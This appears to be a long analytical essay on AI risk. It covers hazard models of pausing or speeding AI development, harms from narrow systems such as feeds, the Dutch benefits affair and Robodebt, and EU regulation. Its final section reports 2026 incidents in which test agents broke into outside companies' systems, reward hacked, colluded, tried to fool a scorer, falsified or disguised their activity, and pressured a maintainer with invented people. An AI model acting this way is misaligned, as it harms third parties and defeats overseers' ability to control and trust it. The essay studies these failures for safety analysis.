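So far, AI has appeared only as a single step at the end of the delay. Real systems will already be in use while people wait, and some of them may be dangerous. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, allows for this by giving AI both a state hazard and a step hazard. The model covers the takeoff, which here ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The catastrophe is a catastrophic failure or a loss of control. Its hazard per month is

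hazard = (h(F) + k(F) × pace) × exp(−S)

where F is the capability of the most advanced system. The term h(F) is the state hazard, the monthly danger of having a system of that capability in use. The term k(F) is the danger of each unit of progress, when developers train a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. Multiplying it by the pace of progress gives the step hazard per month.

S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of about 0.69 in S halves both kinds of hazard. The knowledge carries over, so a method that researchers discover this year also lowers the hazard of all later systems. The safety yield is the amount that a month of research adds to S.

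The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the hazard over the whole takeoff, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−H). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. The probability is slightly lower than H because a catastrophe can happen only once.

The equation shows why a delay with no safety yield only adds exposure. Suppose developers go half as fast. Each month carries half as much step hazard, but there are twice as many months, so the total step hazard is unchanged. The total state hazard doubles, because people live with each generation of systems for twice as long. If S never grows, nothing offsets the increase. A complete pause stops the step hazard, but it returns in full when development resumes, and the state hazard continues throughout.

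Suppose the remaining development carries a cumulative hazard of 1.39, which means a 75% chance of catastrophe, current systems carry a state hazard of 1% a month, and developers pause for a year. If research during the pause does not reduce later hazards, the pause adds 0.12 to the cumulative hazard and raises the chance of catastrophe to about 78%. With the safety yield that Gan assumes, a year of research cuts all later hazards to about 36% of their original level, and the same pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 43%.

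Another month of pause is worthwhile if it removes more future hazard than it adds in the present. This is roughly the case when the safety yield multiplied by all the hazard still ahead exceeds that month's state hazard. At Gan's yield of 0.086 a month, and with a hazard of 1.39 still ahead, a month of research removes about 0.12, so a pause would be worthwhile even if current systems had a state hazard of 10% a month. If only 0.05 lay ahead, a month would remove about 0.004, and a state hazard of 1% a month would be enough to justify ending the pause. A pause is therefore most useful when most of the danger is still to come and the systems already in use are fairly safe.

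The form of the equation is more useful than the numbers Gan puts into it. The inputs are illustrative, and Gan says they are not estimates of the risk. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan treats it as the upper end of a range and also reports results for 25%. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, is the sole author of the working paper and used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code.

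Gan set the safety yield just as indirectly, choosing it so that a twelve-month pause would lower the 75% to 40%, another figure from the same worked example. The model is therefore not evidence that a year's pause would achieve this reduction, because Gan assumed that result when setting the yield. Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes.

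The equation also depends heavily on the assumption that knowledge gained from today's systems carries over to much stronger ones. If today's methods fail on those systems, exp(−S) overstates the benefit of early research. Gan also counts danger only until the end of the takeoff, assuming that an AI still under control at that point can help align its successors. If it cannot, some of the danger comes after the period the model covers.

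### When faster progress is safer

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner apply the same kind of reasoning to technology in general. Many people who worry about the long-term future think humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and should slow down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that the period may be dangerous but argue that this is often a reason to get through it sooner.

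Their basic model contains only state risk. The hazard at any moment depends on the level of technology. At some levels, for example, people may know how to make nuclear weapons but not yet how to deter their use. Faster growth shortens the time spent at each level. If a dangerous period lasts 100 years with a hazard of 0.5% a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 39%. If growth is twice as fast, the period lasts 50 years and the chance is about 22%.

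Faster growth may raise the hazard for a while, because the more dangerous technologies arrive earlier. But in this model it cannot raise the total risk, because humanity would have had to pass through the same levels of technology anyway and now spends less time at them. A temporary burst of growth makes no difference, however, if the hazard never falls far enough for humanity to have any chance of surviving in the long run.

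This argument weakens when safety does not keep pace with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a policy factor that shrinks as time passes. If technology grows slowly enough, the policy factor shrinks faster than technology grows, and the yearly hazard falls quickly enough to keep the total risk finite. If technology grows too fast for the policy factor to offset, the chance of surviving indefinitely drops to zero.

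Much of the concern about AI fits this example. Alignment research takes time, and it may not speed up just because capabilities do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that an ideal government would spend more on safety as people became richer, because people would have more to lose and could more easily afford to give up some consumption. They compare the result to the environmental Kuznets curve, the pattern in which pollution first rises and later falls as a country gets richer. They are describing what governments should do, so their argument offers little comfort if governments do otherwise.

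Transition risk makes the effect of growth uncertain even in theory. If each discovery carries a fixed danger, the speed of growth has no direct effect on total risk, as with the step hazard in Gan's equation. But running several dangerous experiments at once may be riskier than running them one after another, for example because the people who would deal with an accident in one laboratory are busy with one in another. In that case, faster growth adds to the danger, although a better policy response could still offset this.

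For AI, the result depends on how much of the danger is state risk. If the most dangerous time is a long period when capable, poorly understood systems are in everyday use, there is a case for moving through it quickly. If most of the danger lies in creating AGI, hurrying has no such benefit and leaves less time to prepare. Trammell and Aschenbrenner do not estimate which is closer to the truth.

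### If nobody ever builds AGI

Some people want the absence of AGI to be permanent. In *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that AGI is not inevitable and that society should close "the gates to AGI and superintelligence". He sets out a way to prevent anyone from building them, with appendices on accounting for computing power and making developers strictly liable for harm. He wants AI to remain a human tool instead, and thinks such AI could still do a great deal of good.

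If AGI were never built, its step risk would disappear. State risks, such as those from nuclear weapons and asteroids, would be as high as before, and humanity would have to deal with them without the help of an aligned AGI.

How much that matters depends on the background hazard. Suppose again that building AGI now would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe but would end all other dangers if it went well. At a background hazard of 0.1% a year, a world without AGI would reach the same 20% cumulative risk after about 220 years. At the 0.003% a year that *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* gives for state risks alone, it would take more than 7,000 years. Somebody who cares mostly about the next few generations could reasonably prefer never to build AGI. That position would be harder to accept for somebody who cares as much about the distant future, but they could still favour waiting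 for as long as safety research was making progress.

Any constant hazard eventually drives the chance of survival toward zero. This is why, in the two-risk model, humanity should always build AGI eventually, even if it is extremely dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner similarly find that humanity has no chance of surviving indefinitely if all technology stagnates permanently. But a ban on AGI would still leave people free to develop vaccines, deflect asteroids and dismantle nuclear weapons, perhaps with the help of narrow AI. If they kept lowering the hazard, humanity could have a good chance of surviving indefinitely without AGI.

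A more practical difficulty is that a ban has to hold every year. Suppose each year there is a 1% chance that somebody breaks it and builds AGI, with the same 20% risk of catastrophe. Over a century, the chance that the ban fails is about 63%, and the chance of a catastrophe from AGI is about 13%. That is less than 20%, but it grows the longer the ban has to last. Continued alignment research would make a breach less dangerous, so even a government that never intended to build AGI would have a reason to fund it.

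## Harm and governance problems from narrow systems

A permanent ban on AGI would leave social media feeds, fraud-scoring models and protein design software in use. Some people conclude that governance cannot wait for AGI, because systems like these already affect what people read and whether the state treats them fairly. Wray (2026) complains in *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* that safety too often becomes urgent only after something has gone wrong. But narrow systems cause harm for different reasons. Some pursue a bad goal, while others do what their owners asked and the owners are the problem. Alignment research would help much more in some of these cases than in others.

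### Social media feeds

A social network has far more posts than anyone can read, so a recommender system chooses which to show. The company wants to keep people entertained so that they see more advertisements. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains that this aim is too general to determine which post a user should see next. Companies therefore use a measurable substitute called engagement, which includes likes, replies, shares and time spent on a post.

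A social media feed's ranking system estimates how likely a user is to respond to a post in different ways, such as liking it or replying. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results, and shows the posts with the highest totals first. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement and gave a reply up to 27 times the weight of a like (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*).

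Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. She has a 3% chance of liking an insulting post about her political party, but a 1% chance of replying to object. If her feed's ranking counts a like as 1 and a reply as 27, the photo scores 0.127 and the insult scores 0.30. The insult ranks above the photo even if she would much rather see the photo.

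In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter users' revealed preferences (what they do) with their stated preferences (what they say they want). In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then answered questions about all the posts in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

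The ranked posts expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward political opponents, by 0.24. (A standard deviation measures how much posts usually differ from one another, so these are small to medium effects.) The ranked posts also left readers feeling worse about the other party. Participants liked the ranked posts very slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked the ranked political posts less than the recent political ones, by 0.18.

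Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the posts each participant said they wanted. These posts were less angry and partisan, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Giving people what they ask for would fix part of the problem and might leave them hearing less from their opponents. The simulation could only choose from about twenty posts per person, though, and a real platform would have many more civil posts.

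Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap in 2024, when they studied the values that posts on X expressed, such as tradition or care for others. Among 715 American users, posts from the accounts people followed tended to express the values those users professed, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the ranking promoted correlated at −0.15 with users' own. When the researchers repeated the study, the mismatch held for Democrats but not for Republicans. They suspect that replies are partly responsible, because people often reply to posts they object to and the system counts a reply as a sign of interest. They have not yet tested this experimentally.

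None of this proves that the order of posts changes attitudes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested this directly during the 2024 presidential campaign in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. They had 1,256 X users install a browser extension that could rearrange their feeds without the company's help. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. After three days with no changes, some participants saw far fewer of these posts for a week and others saw more. Each group had its own control group.

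The study's preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), reports that people who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). People who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and his colleagues compare each shift to about three years of the recent growth in partisan dislike in the United States. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 4.06 for the first. Beckwith, in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes*, adds that nobody knows whether the effects last.

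In the preprint's data, political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. This complicates the case against engagement, because the ranking may promote hostility partly by promoting politics.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) described a larger experiment that found a smaller effect. It tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. Some of the rankings promoted posts likely to appeal to both parties, and another added news from reliable outlets. Together they narrowed the gap between users' feelings about their own party and the other party by about 1.5 degrees. They had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. Earlier large experiments on Facebook and Instagram had found no effect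 on polarisation. There is good evidence that feeds are optimised for something other than what their users want, at least in politics, but only moderate evidence that this does much damage.

Whether this is an alignment failure depends on whose intentions count. The system serves its users poorly, but it does roughly what the company built it to do. Alignment research has already helped to measure the problem. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment research centre at Berkeley, funded the Twitter audit, according to an earlier version of the paper (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). Stray also works there. Platforms have a huge number of clicks to learn from but very few survey answers, and more research could help with this technical obstacle.

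It cannot make a company adopt a feed that earns less from advertising. But the loss in revenue may be smaller than it seems. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, people with the alternative rankings spent about 20 seconds more per day on X but slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority gives parents money toward the cost of childcare. From 2013, it used a self-learning model to give each application a risk score, and staff examined the applications with the highest scores. One of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory. In 2021, Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* that the staff who examined an application were not told why the model had given it a high score.

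The repayment demands that followed did the most damage. Officials who found a small mistake, such as a missing signature, could demand the whole year's benefit back, which might come to tens of thousands of euros. The country's highest administrative court accepted this practice until 2019. Many parents could not find out what they had supposedly done wrong. The affair harmed tens of thousands of families. A parliamentary committee called its report *Unprecedented Injustice*, and the government resigned in January 2021.

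The model was flawed and contributed to the harm, since it treated foreign nationality as a reason for suspicion. But the authority had begun its harsh recoveries years before it had the model, and it also chose families to investigate by other means, so many parents would have faced ruinous demands over trivial errors even without the model. If the recoveries had not been so harsh, the parents the model flagged would still have faced an unfair inspection, but most would not have lost their savings. The affair was therefore mainly an institutional failure, which the software made worse.

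Alignment research would have helped only a little. Officials wanted strict enforcement, and a model better aligned with their wishes might have found them more families to pursue. Fairness research could have exposed the use of nationality, although anyone who read the list of inputs could also have noticed it. The parents mostly needed protections that have little to do with AI, such as a stated reason for the decision, a proportionate penalty and a court willing to overrule the tax authority.

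### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme that became known as Robodebt. It compared the income people had reported while receiving benefits with their tax office records. The benefits agency needed people's earnings for each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for a longer period. The scheme divided that total evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as the person's earnings in each.

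For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She would correctly report no income while unemployed. Her tax record would show A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would treat that A$1,000 as undeclared income in every fortnight she was on benefits and calculate a debt.

Before Robodebt, staff investigated discrepancies of this kind, for example by asking employers for pay records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to prove that they did not owe the money, sometimes with payslips several years old. The government claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people before it conceded that the debts had no legal basis. A Royal Commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

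Robodebt, which people often cite as an example of harm from AI, was almost certainly not AI as the European Union's AI Act defines it. The Act describes an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A spreadsheet could do Robodebt's calculation. A machine-learning model that estimated each person's income in each fortnight would have been AI, and it might well have made fewer mistakes.

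The case is still relevant to governance because it shows how little intelligence a system needs to do harm on a large scale. The error was averaging people's income, and it became a disaster because the government applied it to hundreds of thousands of people, removed most of the human checking and made recipients prove that they owed nothing. Alignment research would not have helped, because the software did what its designers specified. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the averaging was not consistent with the law. The most useful safeguard would have been a minister or senior official who acted on that advice.

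### Biological design tools

Scientists use AI to predict the shapes of proteins and to design new ones, which can speed up work on vaccines and medicines. The same tools could help someone make a toxin or pathogen more dangerous. Some of them, such as AlphaFold 3, are on the border between narrow and general-purpose. But an attacker would not need general ability, so the absence of AGI gives no protection against this kind of misuse.

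Other obstacles give some protection. Many computer-generated designs fail when scientists test them, and an attacker would also need materials, equipment and considerable practical skill. No publicly known attack has involved a biological design tool, so the evidence here is about possible harm, whereas the Dutch and Australian cases harmed a great many people.

However, the tools can weaken existing safeguards. Companies that sell synthetic DNA use software to check orders for dangerous sequences. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that this software could miss some AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. The team tested this only on computers and made none of the proteins. Before publishing, it worked with the software's makers on a fix that caught most, but not all, of the redesigned versions.

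The danger is deliberate misuse, which alignment with the user's intentions would not reduce. The useful measures are restricting who can use the most capable tools, removing some data on dangerous pathogens from training, and screening DNA orders better. Research on training AI systems to refuse requests could help where people reach a design tool through a chatbot, but it does little for specialised software that takes in one protein and returns another.

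### How the European Union regulates narrow systems

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers AI systems that fall short of AGI. It mostly regulates AI by what people use it for. The same kind of software can be subject to many requirements when it sorts job applicants but almost none when it sorts holiday photos. The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose models, but narrow systems, such as those used for credit scoring, can also fall under strict rules.

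The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. The next tier down is "high-risk" uses, many of which are listed in an annex. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples, and the annex also includes decisions about public benefits. Other high-risk systems are built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.

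A company that develops a high-risk system must identify its risks and manage them for as long as the system is in use. It must check the quality of the training data and look for bias, write technical documentation, and ensure that the system keeps logs. It must also make the system accurate and secure, and design it so that people can oversee and overrule it. Organisations that use such a system must assign competent people to oversee it. Public bodies must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it. A person subject to a serious decision can ask for an explanation.

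Under these duties, a check for bias should have caught the use of nationality in the Dutch affair, and parents could have demanded an explanation of the model's part in the decision. But the Act would not have stopped officials from reclaiming a year's benefit over a missing signature. It would probably not have applied to Robodebt at all, because Robodebt was not AI by the Act's definition.

The AI Act also does little about the other two kinds of system. Ordinary social media feeds are not on its high-risk list, although the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their feeds and offer a version that does not rely on profiling. Biological design tools may also fall outside the AI Act, since it exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Regulating by use lets lawmakers act before anyone builds AGI, but it covers only the uses they thought to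 include.

It also takes time. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them with an amending law, the AI Omnibus. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Omnibus was signed on 8 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Systems on the list of high-risk uses now have until 2 December 2027, a delay of sixteen months. AI inside regulated products has until 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

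The Omnibus did not suspend the whole Act. FPF (2026), a think tank on privacy and technology, notes that the general date of application stayed the same. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists changes that tighten the Act, including new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the EU's AI Office.

The delay could be worthwhile if it leads to better compliance. Companies can hardly follow a rule if they cannot tell whether it applies to them, and the European Commission's guidance on which systems count as high-risk was still a draft when the Omnibus appeared, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. FPF reports that the Commission has also yet to issue guidelines on several of the main duties, including risk management and quality management.

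But the harm these duties are meant to prevent is mostly a state risk, which accumulates for as long as faulty systems stay in use. A biased model that scores benefit claims in 2026 can keep doing so for another sixteen months without meeting the new requirements. Other laws still apply, including those on data protection and discrimination. The Dutch regulator used data protection law against the tax authority, but its finding came seven years after the model went into use.

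### Counting incidents

People who argue for acting now often point to the growing number of AI incidents. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, reports 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The figures come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases. Wray uses them as evidence that safeguards are falling behind.

They are weak evidence for that, because the count does not adjust for how much people use AI. If use doubled between the two years while incidents rose by 55%, the average use became less likely to cause an incident. Journalists may also have become quicker to report such cases, or to describe a software fault as an AI fault.

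The number of recorded incidents depends heavily on who is counting. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* reports that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Both records show a rise, which makes a real increase more likely, but neither reliably measures how many incidents there are.

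A count of incidents also does not measure severity or identify causes. A chatbot's embarrassing answer and a scheme that wrongly accuses 400,000 people might each count as one incident. As Help Net Security notes, the figures combine unintended outputs with misuse and operational failures, so an increase could come entirely from fraud rather than alignment failures. The totals also do not separate narrow systems from general-purpose ones.

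Some harms may never be recorded as incidents. A social media feed that makes people slightly angrier every day does not produce an event for anyone to report. Harm to benefit claimants can stay hidden for years, because each family sees only the letter it receives and may assume that it made the mistake. Incident counts are useful for finding cases to investigate, but governments cannot use them to compare the danger of narrow systems with that of AGI, which nobody has built.

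### Whether these harms are limited and correctable

Someone who worries mainly about AGI can accept everything above and still object that societies can correct these harms, whereas a loss of control over AGI could be permanent. The Australian government stopped averaging incomes and paid refunds, the Dutch state is compensating parents, and a platform can change its ranking in an afternoon. On this view, societies can deal with narrow systems by trial and error and should save their greatest efforts for preventing a loss of control.

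The difference is a good reason to give the worst risks special attention. The previous section's calculations would not count a benefits scandal as an existential catastrophe. But the objection treats all narrow systems as alike. Misuse of a biological design tool could contribute to a pandemic, and refunds could not repair that harm. Harm from many smaller failures might also accumulate over time.

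Even ordinary harms can be harder to reverse than the objection assumes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this in an experiment on X in which some users switched between the ranked feed and a chronological one. The experiment involved 4,965 active users in the United States in 2023, according to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*. Nature Asia reports that people who moved to the ranked feed adopted more conservative policy priorities and became more likely to follow conservative activists, while those who moved away from it hardly changed.

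A likely reason is that people keep following the accounts they found through the ranked feed, so those accounts still fill their chronological feed. Turning off the ranking therefore does not undo its influence. However, the experiment did not find catastrophic harm, and Stray and colleagues point out that it found no change in how much people disliked the other party.

Correcting a system also requires someone willing to do it. Robodebt ran for about four years after lawyers had warned against it, and Dutch parents spent years trying to get officials and judges to listen. The software in both cases was easy to switch off, but people kept it running because they trusted it, expected it to save money, or didn't want to admit a mistake. The same motives could keep a company from shutting down a much more capable system that had begun to worry its staff.

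This is a reason to set up independent audits, records, rights of appeal and whistleblower protections before AGI arrives. They would help people who receive false demands for money, and they might help people notice a more serious failure in time. They would not be enough to control a misaligned AGI. The averaging in Robodebt could not hide its errors or copy itself to another computer, so Robodebt gives no evidence about whether people could stop a system that could.

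## Alignment failures in general-purpose agents short of AGI

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's computers, and some of them worked on ways to falsify the record of their actions. The software behind Robodebt could do neither. The models involved predate Astra, so if Astra falls short of AGI, they presumably do too. The case is the best evidence so far that alignment risk exists without AGI, although people disagree about how much of it was an alignment failure.

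### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, was an unintended result of OpenAI testing how well its models could hack. The test used a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a code, called a flag, that proves it got in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access. OpenAI left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products to find out what the models could do.

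The benchmark's makers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible because the specified weakness could not be exploited, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 8 July, an agent with one of these tasks left a request for help where other agents could see it. Within three hours, about 50 agents had posted more than a thousand messages on this improvised message board. By 13 July, some 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. These agents were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started. About 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

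METR found that the agents broke into Hugging Face because they hoped its data would reveal how an automatic scorer worked. Early reports, including one in The Decoder, had said that they wanted to steal solutions to the benchmark. But within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. They had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected a scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

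Here, an agent "expected" or "hoped" something if it wrote so in its chain of thought, the working notes a model produces before it acts. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 records of agents' work. Most were far too long for a person to read, so the team left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR could not rule out that the model had given a misleading picture, so the number of messages is more certain than the reasons they were sent.

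Many agents noted that the attack lay outside their task and took part anyway. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. Of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. A few refused, and some acted to stop the transfer of private data.

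The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. When it disclosed the attack three days later, it had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not know either. The agents went on to gain administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters, and the investigation that traced the attack to them did not begin until a security alert on 19 July. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

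### Breaches in Anthropic's tests and at a British institute

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic reached had noticed. In every case the prompt said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. An outside company had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between it and Anthropic had left them connected to the internet.

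In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. It recognised that the company was real, carried on, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The model then used a security company's leaked credentials to get into that company's systems. In the remaining run, an internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped once it concluded that the target was real. In August, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in records that its first search had missed. A much wider search then found no others as serious.

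The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed suspicious traffic leaving its own test systems on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of hacking exercises with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

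In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them had escaped. It had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

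### Wrong goals, bad instructions or poor security

Early accounts stressed the design of the tests. Fortune (2026) reported a Hugging Face employee's view that the intruding agent was not trying to break things and was only mapping out what it could do. Anthropic described its own cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had been told to capture a flag, and the prompt gave it reason to think everything it could reach was part of a game.

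This explanation fits Opus 4.7 fairly well. Nobody had told it which systems were off limits, and the real company had the same name as the intended target. When Anthropic later reran parts of the episode with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

Bad instructions are a poor explanation for what OpenAI's agents did. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified weakness, and many of them acknowledged in writing that they were going beyond their task. An impossible task might lead an agent to complain or give up, but it hardly accounts for knowingly breaking the rules. AISI also found that bad instructions did not fully explain what it saw. Some of its prompts wrongly led agents to think that the exercise had no permitted solution, but agents sometimes broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly.

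By September, Anthropic had withdrawn much of its original defence. It concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. Researchers restarted the model from various points in the record, adding clearer signs that its targets were real. The model then acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the model had simply been mistaken about its surroundings, it should have changed its behaviour sooner.

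Poor security contributed. Properly sealed environments would have kept the agents at OpenAI and Anthropic away from outsiders. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But weak security explains only how the agents reached other people's computers, not why they attacked them. Developers should fix the security, but that would not remove the agents' tendency to attack.

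The behaviour most likely comes from training. Developers reward agents for high scores, and an agent can learn to get the score without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. OpenAI found that fairly elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to its research model, and that the training then reinforced it. Anthropic tested the connection in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. Eight of its ordinary models never carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. The simulated break-in was deliberately easy, so the experiment measured the models' willingness to attack more than their skill.

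Commercial judgement also played a part at Anthropic. The company trained two versions of Mythos 5. One version's training included impossible tasks where it could earn a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, largely because its staff found it much more usable, and now regards that choice as a mistake.

These are alignment failures in the sense that the agents pursued something other than what people intended. The agent in the coin game had the same kind of fault but could not do damage with it. The cases do not show that the agents had large ambitions of their own. Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task. At OpenAI, some agents dropped their own tasks to collect credentials and access for the group. This is more worrying, but the group was still trying to pass a test.

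Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before OpenAI had connected it with its own agents. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the incidents were a publicity stunt, which some commentators wondered about, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

### How far the test conditions weaken the evidence

None of this happened while a customer was using a product. The agents were told to hack, many had impossible tasks, and some ran for days. OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the standard ChatGPT instructions and software. An opinion article in Daily Maverick argues for urgent preparation but also advises care in extrapolating from such an unusual test.

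The rates also vary widely. Mythos 5 broke the rules in about a fifth of its runs at AISI, while Anthropic at first found break-ins in six of about 141,000 runs. Anthropic's total probably includes many runs in which the agent never had a working connection, so the resulting rate understates the danger from an agent that does. AISI's figure comes from a few dozen attempts at a hard hacking exercise with internet access. Neither figure can be used to estimate how often agents misbehave in ordinary work.

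These conditions would be unusual for a customer, but developers regularly test their strongest models with some safeguards off. AISI observes that harm can now arise in these internal settings without anyone misusing a public product. The behaviour also seems to extend beyond hacking. Anthropic gave its models simulated software and data-engineering tasks that they could complete only by crossing the boundary of their sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to cross it about 60% of the time, although the newer Mythos 5.1 almost never did.

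### The risk from agents already in use

Lowenstein Sandler, another law firm, cautioned after the first two announcements that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, but thought they showed that the risk was no longer hypothetical. AISI's report followed within days. The state risk from misaligned agents is therefore above zero before anyone has built AGI, but these incidents do not establish how large it is. Gan's model, for example, counts only catastrophes, and there is no evidence that any of these incidents came close to one.

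People recovered from all of these incidents. Hugging Face revoked the agents' access, the software registry removed the malicious package in less than an hour, and the open-source maintainer rejected the code. Some of this was luck. A large share of OpenAI's agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running early on 12 July, and METR could not discover why. AISI says that in several of its cases only human vigilance kept the agent from succeeding.

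The agents met two of Bengio and colleagues' three conditions for a loss of control. They had access to other people's systems and, at least in these tests, the propensity to misuse it. They lacked the third, the capability to stay beyond human control, because people could end the runs and cancel the credentials once they noticed. But eleven days passed between the first message on the July message board and the alert that led OpenAI to investigate.

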